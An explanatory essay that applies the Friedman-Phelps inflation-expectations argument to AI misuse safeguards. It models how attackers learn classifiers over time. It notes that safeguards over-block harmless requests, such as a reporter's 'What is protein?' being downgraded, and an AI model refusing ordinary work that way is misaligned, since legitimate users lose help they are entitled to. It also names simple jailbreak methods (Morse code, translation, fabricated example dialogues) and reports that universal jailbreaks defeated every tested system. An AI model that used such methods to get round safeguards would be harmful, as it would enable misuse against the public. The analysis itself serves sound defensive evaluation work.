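# Do AI safety gains fade as users and attackers adapt? The Friedman-Phelps argument applied to deployed safeguards

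## Safeguards on deployed AI models and the figures used to judge them

A deployment-time intervention is a measure that acts on an AI model while people are using it. If its purpose is to reduce misuse, such as getting the model's help with fraud, hacking or weapons, it is usually called a safeguard. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rely on safeguards that include filters on incoming messages, rules that make the model decline certain requests, account bans and identity checks at sign-up.

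When a developer switches on a new safeguard, measured misuse often falls. Nobody knows at that point whether the fall will last, because the people the safeguard stopped have only just encountered it. Some will give up, and others will reword their requests or find a workaround on a forum and soon try again. Economists faced a similar question in the late 1960s, when Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps argued that inflation lowers unemployment only until people come to expect it.

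There is little direct evidence on whether AI safety gains fade as users and attackers adapt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of research on AI risks, lists the shortage of evidence on how well safeguards work in real use as a key challenge for policymakers, and says that developers differ widely in how much they disclose. Most of the public evidence is either a success rate from a test or a count from live use, and the two measure different things.

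### What the safeguards do

The most basic safeguard is refusal, in which the model declines a request. Developers train this behaviour before release, but it takes effect when someone makes a request. Most large developers also use safety classifiers, separate and smaller AI systems that flag or block harmful requests or answers. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical arrangement for a hypothetical developer. One classifier checks every request. If the request passes, a second classifier checks it together with the model's answer, since an innocent-looking request may draw a harmful answer.

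When safeguards block a request to Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026, the system passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). An ordinary user still gets some answer, and an attacker gets only what the weaker model could have supplied anyway.

Other safeguards act on the user. In Clymer and colleagues' scheme, repeated suspicious requests lead first to a suspension, then to a warning and a ban, and a human reviewer reports the worst cases to the authorities. A ban does little if the user can quickly open a new account, so the scheme also includes identity checks like those banks use. Such checks can also widen access. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a programme that gives security professionals fuller use of a model's hacking-related abilities based on their identity. Rate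 limits cap the number of requests an account can send in a given time, which slows methods that need many tries.

Monitoring after the fact can catch misuse that no single message reveals. A user might ask in one conversation how to reach a car's ignition switch and in another which of its wires need to touch. Neither question looks suspicious by itself, but an analyst or a program reviewing the logs later might connect them.

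The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, sorts safeguards by function in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. System safeguards stop people who have access to a model from getting harmful behaviour out of it, access safeguards stop would-be misusers from reaching the model at all, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two kinds effective over time. Maintenance can be aggressive. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper retrains its classifiers every 24 hours on newly found attacks, pays outsiders to report new ones, and buys them on black markets when the price drops to something a novice might pay. The safeguard on a real product therefore often keeps changing, and a measured fall in misuse may be due to the original filter or to months of repairs.

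Almost none of this applies to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Whoever runs one can switch off the classifiers and cheaply train the model to stop refusing requests.

### Who reacts to a safeguard

Determined attackers have a specific goal and will work to achieve it. Clymer and colleagues base their risk estimates on a fairly modest attacker, a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. This novice doesn't have to be good at evading safeguards, because hobbyists with no harmful aim may find a method and post it. Once a model is public, far more people probe it than any test team could include.

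Casual misusers, who are curious, angry or want a shortcut, try once or twice, and a refusal may be enough to stop them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates filters on requests and answers as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse risks, but notes that some attacks get through. Even casual misusers sometimes succeed. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says that coverage was uneven even within a single category of misuse, and that models answered some malicious requests without being tricked.

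A false positive is a harmless request that a safeguard blocks, and ordinary users encounter these far more often than they encounter anything dangerous. *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* (2026), an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, describes how a reporter typed "What is protein?" into Claude Fable 5 and was downgraded to a weaker model. OpenAI concedes that restrictions of this sort have caused "friction for good-faith work", because a request to find vulnerabilities in code looks the same whether the sender means to fix them or use them. Ordinary users also adapt, by avoiding certain words, complaining or switching to another company, and any of these puts pressure on the developer to loosen the filter.

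How long a safeguard's gain lasts depends partly on whose misuse it reduced. If misuse falls by 50% because casual misusers lost interest, there is no obvious reason for the fall to reverse. It could reverse if it came from determined attackers who are still looking for a way around the safeguard. A chart of the first week would look the same in both cases.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past a safeguard. Attackers have used methods as simple as writing the request in Morse code, translating it into Swahili, or preceding it with a list of made-up examples of an assistant answering more harmful questions. Many leading models now resist most of these methods, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but people keep finding new ones.

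Jailbreaks range from narrow ones, which work on a few harmful requests or perhaps only one, to universal ones, which work on a wide range of them. Clymer and colleagues define a universal jailbreak strictly, as a procedure that turns any question into a new one that draws the same response unrestricted access would give. The procedure must also be automatic or trivial for a person to carry out. By the end of 2025, the AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The answers it obtained with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

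Reach matters because a serious project needs many answers. When Anthropic introduced stronger protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in May 2025, it aimed them at universal jailbreaks and said they were not meant to defend against other kinds. An attacker gains much more from a method that works on every step of a long laboratory procedure than from coaxing out one fact, particularly a fact that is in a textbook. How far a method has spread also matters. Anthropic's 2026 draft severity scale for hacking-related jailbreaks gives a public technique the top score for discoverability and gives zero to one that a trusted tester keeps confidential.

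### Attack success rate and misuse rate

The attack success rate is the share of test attacks that get a harmful answer. The misuse rate is the number of successful harmful uses of a deployed model, per million requests or per user. Reports that a safeguard has improved usually rely on the attack success rate, though the public has reason to care about the misuse rate.

An attack success rate depends on a set of harmful requests, an attack method, and a judge (often another AI model) that decides whether an answer counts as harmful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that each of these can change the rate while the model stays the same. One widely used set of 160 "harmful" requests included a question about tips for using adult dating apps. In a constructed example, two systems each give harmful answers half the time, but the judge makes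 different kinds of mistakes on each, so their measured attack success rates are 46% and 60%.

The number of tries has the largest effect. If a request has a 1% chance of drawing a harmful answer on each try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries, the number used in one published study, is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. The same model could therefore be reported as having a 1% or a 98% success rate for attackers, depending on how many tries are counted. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in real tests, attackers who use prompt injection, which means feeding a model inputs designed to get round its safeguards, succeed about half the time when they have ten tries. If the tries were independent and equally likely to succeed, a success rate of about 7% per try would produce that result.

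An invented example shows how the misuse rate and the attack success rate can diverge. Out of every million requests to a model, 100 come from people who want something harmful. Each person asks once, and 40 of them get it. The misuse rate is 40 per million requests, and a test that copies their attacks, with one try each, gives an attack success rate of 40%. The developer then adds a safeguard that cuts the chance of success to 4% per try, reruns the test, and accurately reports that the attack success rate has fallen tenfold.

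But the 100 people notice the change, and each is now willing to try up to twelve times with slightly different wording. The chance that at least one of twelve tries works is 1 − 0.96¹², about 39%. So 39 of them succeed, and the misuse rate is 39 per million. (The retries add at most 1,100 requests to the million, too few to matter.) Misuse has hardly changed, even though the test result was correct.

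The misuse rate is sensitive to small changes in the assumptions. If half of the 100 are casual misusers who leave after one refusal, it drops to about 21%. If nobody leaves but the developer bans each account after its fifth failed try, and new accounts are hard to get, it drops to about 18%. The one-try test result is 4% in every version. Assuming that tries are independent also favours the attacker, since a classifier that recognises the topic of a request may block all twelve wordings.

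The misuse rate includes only the misuse that a developer detects. A jailbreak that fools the classifier may also keep the incident out of the statistics, so the measured rate can fall while the true rate rises. Counting harmful answers can also overstate the danger. The AI Security Institute points out that a model's compliance with a harmful request does not show whether the information was accurate or whether a novice could have followed it.

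### Static tests and adaptive attackers

A static test uses a fixed list of attacks collected before the safeguard existed or without regard to it. An adaptive attacker studies the safeguard and changes method in response. Static tests are common because they require few resources and are easy to repeat.

Red-team evaluations can support real conclusions, within limits that Kaur (2026) works out exactly in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If a model gives no harmful answers on a test of 520 prompts, the size of the well-known AdvBench set, that result is about fourteen times as probable under a true harmful-answer rate of 1 in 200 as under a rate of 1 in 100. This is fairly strong evidence for the lower rate over the higher one. The test provides almost no evidence about rarer harms. A clean result is (0.999/0.9995)⁵²⁰, or 0.77, times as probable under a rate of 1 in 1,000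 as under a rate of 1 in 2,000, so it should barely change anyone's mind about which is correct.

The calculation assumes that live requests resemble the test prompts. Kaur lists this as a separate condition and stresses that a harm rate describes the model and the testing procedure together, never the model alone. Adaptive attackers deliberately break the condition by dropping the attacks that the safeguard catches and keeping those it misses. The safeguard therefore causes a set of test prompts that fairly sampled real attacks at launch to become less representative afterwards. The AI Security Institute accordingly advises developers to reassess safeguards regularly after launch, even those that were strong enough at the start.

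Some testers have started to record how much effort an attack takes instead of whether it succeeds. The AI Security Institute had expert attackers try to get two leading models, released six months apart, to answer questions about biological misuse. They found a universal jailbreak for both, so a count of broken systems would show no progress. But jailbreaking the first model took 10 minutes and a publicly known weakness, while the second took more than seven hours and a new method.

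Clymer and colleagues use this kind of effort to estimate risk. Someone who can make Q useful requests per day to an unprotected model needs r/Q days to make r requests. With safeguards, the same work takes r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time spent on evasion, which the developer estimates from how long skilled testers needed. The developer then uses expert judgements of how many days would-be attackers are prepared to invest to estimate what share of them the delay would deter. Clymer and colleagues ran a simulation, with example values, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly appeared and completely defeated the safeguards. Risk took three months to exceed the acceptable level, because attackers still had to do the rest of the work, and eventually levelled off higher than before the jailbreak.

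## The Friedman-Phelps argument about inflation and unemployment

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips compared wage growth with unemployment in the United Kingdom over nearly a century. Wages rose slowly when unemployment was high and quickly when it was low. The usual explanation is that firms have to bid against each other for staff when few people are out of work. Phillips fitted a curve to the figures for 1861 to 1913, and the figures for 1948 to 1957 lay close to it, so the relationship had apparently lasted through two world wars.

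Economists soon drew Phillips curves for other countries, usually with price inflation in place of wage growth, because firms' prices tend to follow the wages they pay. In 1960 Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow described the American curve as a "menu of choice" between unemployment and price stability. Kevin Hoover's article on the Phillips curve for Econlib, an online economics library, illustrates the trade-off with a curve fitted to US data for 1961 to 1969. On that curve, lowering unemployment from 6% to 5% would have raised inflation by a little more than half a percentage point, and going from 5% to 4% would have raised it by about one and a quarter points.

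If the curve is a menu, a government can pick the combination of inflation and unemployment it dislikes least and stay there indefinitely. Humphrey, in *The Evolution and Policy Implications of Phillips Curve Analysis* (1985), suggests that this idea appealed to officials because it excused them for failing to deliver full employment and stable prices together, and gave them a reason to keep adjusting the economy.

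### How surprise inflation creates jobs, and why the jobs go away

Edmund Phelps and Milton Friedman independently argued against the menu reading in 1967, Phelps in a journal article and Friedman in his presidential address to the American Economic Association. The address appeared in print the next year as *The Role of Monetary Policy*. Their argument is about wages and prices, but a similar one may apply to attackers who learn how a safeguard works.

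Friedman and Phelps both started from the difference between nominal wages, which are sums of money, and real wages, which are what the money buys. If prices rise by 3%, a 5% pay rise is worth only about 2%. Phillips had used nominal wages, which Friedman said made sense only if everyone expected stable prices and kept expecting them whatever happened. His counterexample was Brazil, where people had come to expect inflation of more than 75% a year. When the government cut inflation to about 45%, unemployment rose sharply because wages were still rising at a pace based on the old expectations. The Phillips curve, treated as a fixed trade-off, would have predicted very low unemployment at 45% inflation.

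The natural rate of unemployment is the rate at which inflation equals what people expect. It is above zero because workers take time to find vacancies, and because their skills and locations often don't match the jobs on offer. Friedman stressed that the natural rate can change. He thought that minimum wages and strong unions raised it in the United States, and that better information about vacancies would lower it. He admitted that nobody could measure it reliably.

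Friedman then supposed that a central bank tries to hold unemployment at 3% when the natural rate is higher. Prices have been stable, and people expect that to continue. The bank makes the money supply grow faster, people spend more, and firms respond by producing more. Prices rise before wages do because firms and workers have already agreed on wages. Each worker therefore costs the firm less in real terms, so the firm hires more. Workers still judge pay offers by the old price level, so the offers look better than they are, and more people accept jobs. Employment can grow only because the real wage has fallen for employers while workers believe it has risen.

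Workers then notice that prices have risen and ask for higher pay. As real wages climb back to where they were, firms lose their reason to employ extra people, and unemployment returns to its former level. Inflation stays high because the central bank is still expanding the money supply at the faster pace. In Friedman's words, "a rising rate of inflation may reduce unemployment, a high rate will not." To get unemployment back down to 3%, the bank would have to push inflation above the new expectations, and then do it again when those caught up.

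Phelps (1967), in *Phillips Curves, Expectations of Inflation and Optimal Unemployment over Time*, reached the same conclusion by asking what a sensible government would do. If it chooses the point it likes best on the curve, with some inflation and unemployment below the natural rate, people learn to expect that inflation, and the whole curve moves up by the same amount. The government now has worse options, chooses again, and the curve moves again. Eventually unemployment returns to the natural rate, with inflation much higher than the government intended.

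Phelps argued that whether a temporary gain in jobs is worth permanently higher inflation later depends on how heavily a society weighs the present against the future. A society that discounts the future could reasonably choose the jobs, but one that gives the future full weight should aim for low inflation, even if getting there requires extra unemployment for a while.

### Two worked examples

The argument fits into two short equations. The first is the Phillips curve with expectations added:

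π = πᵉ − a(u − u∗)

Here π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, u is unemployment and u∗ is the natural rate. The number a measures how strongly inflation reacts when unemployment moves away from the natural rate. If inflation is as expected, u must equal u∗, whatever the inflation rate is.

The second equation describes how people learn. Under adaptive expectations, the rule economists used in the late 1960s, people look at how wrong they were and correct a fixed fraction b of the error each year:

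next year's πᵉ = πᵉ + b(π − πᵉ)

Someone who expected 4% inflation and got 10% was wrong by six points. If b is one half, that person will expect 7% next year.

Let a = 1, u∗ = 5% and b = ½. Inflation has been 2% for years and everyone expects 2%, so unemployment is 5%. The government then raises inflation to 4% and keeps it there.

| Year | Inflation | Expected inflation | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
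| Before the change | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| 1 | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| 2 | 4% | 3% | 4% |
| 3 | 4% | 3.5% | 4.5% |
| 4 | 4% | 3.75% | 4.75% |

By the fourth year, seven-eighths of the first year's gain has gone, although the policy has not changed. The expectations lag is the time people take to adjust fully to a change of policy, and it determines the government's total gain. The yearly gains of 2, 1, ½, ¼ and so on add up to 4, the equivalent of unemployment being one point lower for four years. If people corrected only a tenth of their error each year, the total would be 20. A government that later brings inflation back to 2% would lose the whole gain, since unemployment would then run at 7%, 6%, 5.5% and 5.25% on its way back to 5%.

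Alternatively, the government might insist on keeping unemployment at 4%. Suppose that people expect whatever inflation was last year, so b = 1. With unemployment one point below the natural rate, inflation must be one point above expectations, and so one point above last year's figure. Starting from 2%, it rises to 3%, 4% and 5%, and reaches 12% in the tenth year. Slower learning delays this rise but doesn't prevent it. With b = ½, inflation rises by half a point a year.

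### The coefficient of one

All of this depends on something easy to miss in the Phillips curve equation. Expected inflation enters with a coefficient of one, meaning that an extra point of expected inflation adds a full point to actual inflation at any given level of unemployment. Suppose the coefficient is some smaller number φ:

π = φπᵉ − a(u − u∗)

Once expectations have caught up, πᵉ equals π, and the equation becomes u = u∗ − (1 − φ)π/a. If φ is one, the last term vanishes and inflation has no lasting effect on unemployment. If φ is 0.75, with the other numbers as before, steady inflation of 2% goes with unemployment of 4.5%, and steady inflation of 4% goes with unemployment of 4%. The 5% figure for u∗ is now the unemployment rate when inflation is zero. Raising inflation from 2% to 4% lowers unemployment by two points in the first year, and half a point of that is permanent. In general,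 the share of the initial gain that lasts is 1 − φ. Holding unemployment at 4% also no longer leads to runaway inflation, because inflation settles at 4%.

Phelps addressed this in a footnote. He wrote that if the coefficient were below one, the long-run curve would still slope, though more steeply than the short-run curves, and his criticism of the menu would be somewhat weaker.

The case for a coefficient of one is that people care about real pay. If everyone expects two more points of inflation and adds two points to every wage and price, real wages stay the same, and nobody has a new reason to hire, quit or work longer hours. With a coefficient below one, people would accept lower real pay because the amount of money was larger, even though they knew prices were rising. Economists call this money illusion. The economist John Cochrane, writing in 2018 on the fiftieth anniversary of Friedman's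 address, remarks that the argument was largely theoretical, which is odd given Friedman's reputation as an empiricist. In 1967 the data appeared to favour the other side.

*Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Milton Friedman's Presidential Address* (Hall and Sargent, 2017) describes early attempts by Solow, James Tobin and Robert Gordon to measure the coefficient. Nobody had a direct record of what people expected, so these economists estimated expected inflation as a weighted average of past inflation rates, with weights adding up to one. They generally found a coefficient below one, and concluded that Friedman was only partly right and that some of the trade-off was permanent.

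Thomas Sargent in 1971 and Robert Lucas in 1972 objected that the stand-in for expected inflation was wrong. Suppose inflation averages 2%, and half of any departure from that average usually disappears within a year. If inflation jumps to 4%, a sensible person expects 3% next year, which is one point more than before. If wage growth also rises by one point as a result, the true coefficient is one. An economist who assumes that people expect 4% will attribute the same rise to two points of expected inflation and report a coefficient of one half.

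This objection showed only that the early tests could not settle whether the coefficient is one. Lucas provided better support for a coefficient of one in 1973, when he published a comparison of countries showing that those with high inflation did not have lower unemployment. Hall and Sargent consider the question settled in Friedman's favour. Sargent took part in the dispute, but most early critics of Friedman also accepted his view within about a decade.

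### The 1970s and the length of the lag

US inflation averaged about 2.5% in the 1960s and about 7% in the 1970s. According to Hoover's Econlib article, unemployment rose from about 4% to above 6%. If the Phillips curve had been a stable trade-off between inflation and unemployment, unemployment should have fallen substantially.

Economists often treat this as a triumph for Friedman and Phelps, and it is very hard to reconcile with a fixed trade-off between inflation and unemployment. But they argued that unemployment returns to the natural rate, which does not by itself explain why it ended up above 6%. One answer is that the natural rate was about that high. The Congressional Budget Office later estimated that it was 5.3% in 1950 and rose to a peak of about 6.3% in 1978, so the 4% unemployment of the 1960s would have been unusually low. These estimates give the theory less support than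 they seem to, because they come from fitting an expectations-augmented Phillips curve to the inflation and unemployment data, which already assumes the theory is true.

Friedman noted that a Phillips curve will look stable, as it did in the 1960s, when average inflation, and therefore expected inflation, stays about the same. Phelps suspected that researchers had been averaging several curves, which lay close together because expectations had hardly changed. The old data could not show what would happen if a government deliberately raised inflation and kept it high, because no government had done so in the years they covered.

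Friedman offered figures for the lag but called them a personal judgement. He thought the initial effects of unexpectedly high inflation lasted "something like two to five years" before starting to reverse, and that full adjustment took "a couple of decades". These estimates were for changes in inflation of the size the United States had seen. He thought people adjusted much faster to much larger changes, such as those in South America.

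Some readers have taken Friedman to mean that a government could have twenty years of low unemployment. Nelson (2018), in *Seven Fallacies Concerning Milton Friedman's "The Role of Monetary Policy"*, counts this reading among the fallacies, in a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Misconceptions about Milton Friedman's 1968 Presidential Address* (2018). Most of the effect occurs in the first two to five years, and the remainder fades slowly over decades.

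The worked example, in which people correct half their error each year, therefore adjusts much too fast for Friedman's United States. For expectations to adjust 95% of the way in twenty years, people would have to correct about 14% of their error each year, and nearly half of the initial gain would remain after five years. The equations also have the gain shrinking fastest at the start, while Friedman described an effect that holds up for some years before it begins to fade, so an observer who checked after two years might see no fading and wrongly conclude that the gain was permanent.

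### Rational expectations

In the example where the government holds unemployment at 4%, adaptive expectations imply that people underestimate inflation by exactly one point every year. They never learn to add the missing point, even though someone negotiating a wage would have good reason to notice the error.

Lucas, Sargent and others replaced this rule with rational expectations, which John Muth had proposed in 1961. Under this assumption, people use all the relevant information they have, including what they know about the government's policy, so they don't keep making the same mistake. They can still be wrong, but only in ways they could not have predicted.

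This changes what happens in the table. Suppose the government announces in advance that inflation will be 4% from now on, and everyone believes it. Expected inflation goes straight to 4%, and unemployment is 5% in the first year and every year after, so the temporary gain never appears. By the same reasoning, a government that credibly promises to bring inflation down should be able to do so without a period of high unemployment. Hall and Sargent cite Sargent's 1982 study of four countries that ended extreme inflations by changing their monetary and fiscal policies, without a major slump.

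The strict result requires both rational people and wages and prices that can change at once. Humphrey reports the main objections: a worker on a fixed contract cannot use new information until the contract ends, the government may know things that the public does not, and people need time to understand a new policy. Defenders replied that contracts would get shorter if governments kept taking advantage of them. Economists have since moved partway back toward Friedman's assumption that expectations adjust slowly, which Mankiw and Reis (2018) call "prescient" in *Friedman's Presidential Address in the Evolution of Macroeconomic Thought*. They report that economists now commonly assume limited attention or rules of thumb, but don't agree on which theory to adopt.

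### The Lucas critique and modest changes

In 1976, Lucas drew a broader lesson that economists call the Lucas critique. A statistical relationship estimated under one policy partly reflects how people behaved under that policy. If the policy changes, they may behave differently, which would make the old estimate a poor guide to the new policy's effects.

Sargent explained the point with American football. A team has four attempts, or downs, to advance the ball far enough, and usually kicks it away on the fourth if the first three have failed. If the league allowed only three downs, teams would start kicking on the third. A statistician relying on decades of accurate records would predict that teams almost never kick on third down, and would be wrong from the first game.

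Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is a stronger claim than the Lucas critique. Humphrey (1986), in *From Trade-offs to Policy Ineffectiveness*, states it as the claim that any observed statistical regularity will collapse once the authorities try to exploit it. The Lucas critique gives only a reason to doubt the old estimate, and how much to doubt it depends on how far people's beliefs shift.

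Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest Policy Interventions*, argue that the critique does not apply to every decision. If it did, past data would be nearly useless for policy. Leeper and Zha call a change modest if it does not significantly shift people's beliefs about what kind of policy they are living under. In a model of postwar US monetary policy, they found that many of the changes the Federal Reserve routinely considers are modest, and that an ordinary model based on past behaviour can reliably forecast their effects, which can still be large enough to matter. To identify modest changes, they compare the direct effects of a change with their historical variation, and distrust the forecast when the effects are unusually large.

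A small change in average inflation might go unlearned for a long time. Suppose inflation varies randomly around its average with a standard deviation of one point, independently each year, and a cautious observer decides that the average has moved only when the evidence reaches two standard errors. Detecting a shift of s points then takes about (2/s)² years of data, so a two-point shift takes one year to detect, while a half-point shift takes sixteen. This assumes that nobody announces the change and that people learn only from the inflation figures. Leeper and Zha's test also measures the size of a change, but not how long people need to learn it.

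How long a policy change lasts also matters. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, use models in which the central bank surprises the public again in every period. They accept this assumption for modest changes over short horizons, but warn that people would eventually learn about large or long ones. The best path they found for US interest rates over the eight quarters from the start of 2006 required large surprises several quarters in a row, which they concede makes it less believable that the public would keep being surprised.

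### Disagreements about the history and the theory

Forder (2019), in *Nine views of the Phillips curve*, rejects as a myth the standard story that economists believed in a permanent trade-off between inflation and unemployment until Friedman and Phelps corrected them. He read extensively in the literature of the 1960s and found practically nobody who thought that inflation could lower unemployment for long. He also says that the argument about expectations was commonplace well before 1968. He thinks the myth spread partly because economists used "Phillips curve" for at least eight different things, from a theory of wage bargaining to a label for the bad outcomes of the 1970s.

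Samuelson and Solow's position is the hardest to settle. Forder describes their paper as a rough conference piece that did not recommend inflation. Nelson thinks they did advocate a permanent trade-off. Mankiw and Reis take a position in between, which fits the text best. They say the menu was the main message, but Samuelson and Solow also mentioned that expectations might shift the curve. The underlying idea is certainly older. Humphrey finds it in John Stuart Mill, who argued in 1833 that rising prices can fool producers into making more, until "the delusion ceases". Forder may well be right about who believed what, but that would not affect the Friedman-Phelps argument.

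Two later developments affect the argument more. Cochrane points out that from 2008 to 2018, US unemployment rose sharply and fell all the way back while inflation barely moved. The Phillips curve had become flat, so the number a in the equations is far from constant. Hall and Sargent accept that the curve describes inflation poorly, but maintain that the long-run claim does not need it, because research has not found a lasting effect of monetary policy on unemployment.

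The other challenge is hysteresis, the idea that the natural rate follows actual unemployment. If people who lose their jobs in a recession stay out of work, perhaps because unions bargain only for those still employed, then a temporary rise in unemployment permanently raises the natural rate. Unemployment in France was 1.8% in 1968 and between 7% and 11% for two decades after 1983. Where hysteresis is strong, the effects of an inflation surprise could continue after the surprise ends. Hoover considers hysteresis more relevant to Europe than to the United States, and Mankiw and Reis describe it as a minority view.

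George Akerlof, William Dickens and George Perry argued in papers from 1996 and 2000 that there is a lasting trade-off at low inflation. Their 1996 argument was that firms rarely cut nominal wages. If inflation is 3%, a struggling firm can cut real pay by about 2% by giving a 1% rise. If inflation is zero, it would have to cut nominal pay, and it may dismiss people instead. A little inflation therefore keeps some people in work, even if everyone expects it. Charles Schultze had made a related case in 1959, and Forder notes that many economists accepted very low inflation for similar reasons. These reasons are still part of the case for aiming at a positive inflation rate.

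They later challenged the coefficient of one directly. When inflation is low, many people give it little attention in setting wages and prices, because ignoring it costs them little. The coefficient is then below one, and part of the trade-off lasts as long as inflation stays low. As inflation rises, ignoring it costs them more, and more of them take it fully into account, until the coefficient reaches one and the lasting gain disappears.

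## A simple model of misuse when attackers learn a safeguard

This model applies the Friedman-Phelps argument to misuse. The developer corresponds to the government, and safeguard strength corresponds to inflation because it is what the developer controls. Attackers' learned knowledge of the safeguard corresponds to expected inflation, and the misuse rate corresponds to unemployment.

| In the economic argument | In the misuse model |
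|---|---|
| Inflation, π | Safeguard strength, s |
| Expected inflation, πᵉ | Attackers' learned knowledge, k |
| Unemployment, u | Misuse per million requests, M |
| Natural rate, u∗ | Misuse with no safeguard, M₀ |
| Fraction of the error people correct each year | Fraction of the gap attackers close each period, L |

No published work seems to apply the argument to AI safeguards in this way. The model is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. It has two equations:

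M = M₀ − cs − b(s − k)

next period's k = k + L(s − k)

The gap s − k is the part of the safeguard that attackers have not yet learned. The surprise effect, measured by b, lasts only until attackers learn the safeguard. The cost effect, measured by c, remains afterwards because misuse still takes more time, skill or money, or carries more risk. The second equation is the adaptive expectations rule with new letters. A period could be a day or a month.

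According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Edmund Phelps's Contributions to Macroeconomics* (2006), causation in the Phillips curve can run in either direction. In Phelps's version, unemployment drives inflation, while in Friedman's, an unexpected change in inflation drives unemployment. The misuse model follows Friedman's version because the developer changes the safeguard and misuse responds.

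Once attackers have fully learned the safeguard, k equals s and the surprise term disappears, leaving a long-run misuse rate of M₀ − cs. If c is zero, misuse returns to M₀, which is the exact Friedman-Phelps case. The ratio b/(b + c) corresponds to the coefficient on expected inflation, and it equals one only when c is zero.

### Misuse after a single safeguard

Let M₀ = 100, b = 60, c = 20 and L = 0.3. The developer introduces a safeguard of strength 1 and does not change it afterward.

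| Periods since launch | Attackers' knowledge, k | Misuse per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 38 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 50.6 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 59.4 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 69.9 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 78.3 |
| Long run | 1 | 80 |

Misuse falls by 80% at launch but settles at 20% below its original level. A developer who publishes results straight away will therefore report a gain four times as large as the one that lasts. The surprise effect halves in about two periods.

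The temporary part still has value. If people send the model a million requests per period, the surprise effect prevents 60 harmful uses in the first period, 42 in the second, and 200 in total. The cost effect takes ten periods to prevent 200. A temporary fall could be very useful if, for example, it gives software companies time to fix vulnerabilities before attackers can use the model to exploit them.

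Early data are a poor guide to how much of the gain will last. Suppose that c is zero, b is 80 and attackers learn a little more slowly, with L = 0.225. The first three readings would be 20, 38 and 52, almost the same as in the table, but misuse would eventually return to 100. Real misuse counts are noisy, so nobody could tell the two cases apart after three periods. The difference is clearer after five periods of learning, when misuse would be about 78 in this case and about 70 in the original one.

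The equation does not apply once a developer removes a safeguard. With s back at 0 and k still at 1, it gives a misuse rate of 160, well above the rate before the safeguard existed. Knowing a way past a filter that no longer exists gives an attacker no extra ability, so the model is reasonable only while k is no larger than s. Inflation is different, because a fall in inflation does push unemployment above its natural rate for a while.

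### The strength needed to keep misuse at 20

A developer who is happy with the first result might try to keep it by strengthening the safeguard every period. With c = 20 and b = 60, strength has to rise from 1 to about 1.23, then to 1.43, and so on in ever smaller steps. It covers half the distance from 1 to 4 after about nine periods and never needs to exceed 4. At that point attackers know the safeguard completely, and the cost effect alone keeps misuse at 100 − 20 × 4 = 20.

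Now let c = 0 and b = 80, which gives the same fall in misuse at launch. Misuse stays at 20 only while the safeguard is one unit ahead of what attackers know. Attackers close 0.3 of that unit each period, so the developer must add 0.3 each period, raising the safeguard's strength from 1 to 1.3 to 1.6. Strength reaches 4 after ten periods and has to keep rising, as inflation does when a government holds unemployment below its natural rate.

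A government can let inflation rise for a long time, but a filter that gets stricter every month will eventually block most of what ordinary users ask. If a stricter filter doesn't make misuse harder once attackers have learned it, the developer must sooner or later accept more misuse or offer a product that few people want.

The developer can also replace the safeguard with a different one of the same strength, making some of what attackers know useless. This option has no obvious counterpart in the economic argument. If each change wipes out 30% of attackers' knowledge and they keep learning at the same speed, misuse settles at about 45, with strength still at 1. Frequent retraining of the kind Clymer and colleagues describe might work partly in this way. Replacing safeguards works only as long as the developer keeps finding changes that attackers haven't prepared for.

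### Strategic classification and the cost effect

In the model, c is just a number. Strategic classification, a branch of machine learning theory, helps explain where it might come from. It studies people who change what they show an automated decision rule to get a better result. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that admits students partly by the number of books in their homes, because children from homes with more books do better. Parents who learn this can buy an attic full of books that nobody reads.

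Hardt and colleagues treat this as a game between two players. One publishes a classifier, and the other sees it and can alter the input at some cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to the second player and rejection −1, so turning a rejection into an acceptance is worth 2. The second player therefore alters the input only if doing so costs less than 2.

This player knows the rule from the start, which corresponds to k = s, so the game describes the long run. Suppose the 100 would-be misusers per million requests differ in how long they are willing to spend, spread evenly from zero to ten hours. If getting past the safeguard takes two hours even for someone who knows how, 20 of them give up and 80 carry on, which matches the long-run misuse rate in the table. Getting past a safeguard of strength 4 would take eight hours, and only 20 would carry on. If a known workaround takes no time, nobody gives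 up and c is zero.

Evading a safeguard can also mean giving up some of what the attacker wanted. Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. A spammer could look more honest by removing a link to malware, but the review would then be useless to the spammer. A classifier built using estimates of what spammers would sacrifice by changing their reviews beat a standard one, even when there was little gaming and the estimates were substantially wrong. Similarly, someone who makes a harmful request vague enough to pass a filter may get an answer too vague to use.

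Keeping the details of a safeguard secret would reduce L in the misuse model but would not change the long-run rate. Hardt and colleagues also consider secrecy unreliable, because details leak and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions.

Anticipating evasion also burdens honest people. Suppose 50 books is the right cut-off for the school, and families will buy up to 30 books to get a child in. The school can correct by asking for 80, but a family that already has 60 must then buy 20 books it doesn't need. Similarly, a filter strict enough to catch reworded harmful requests would make more ordinary users reword harmless ones.

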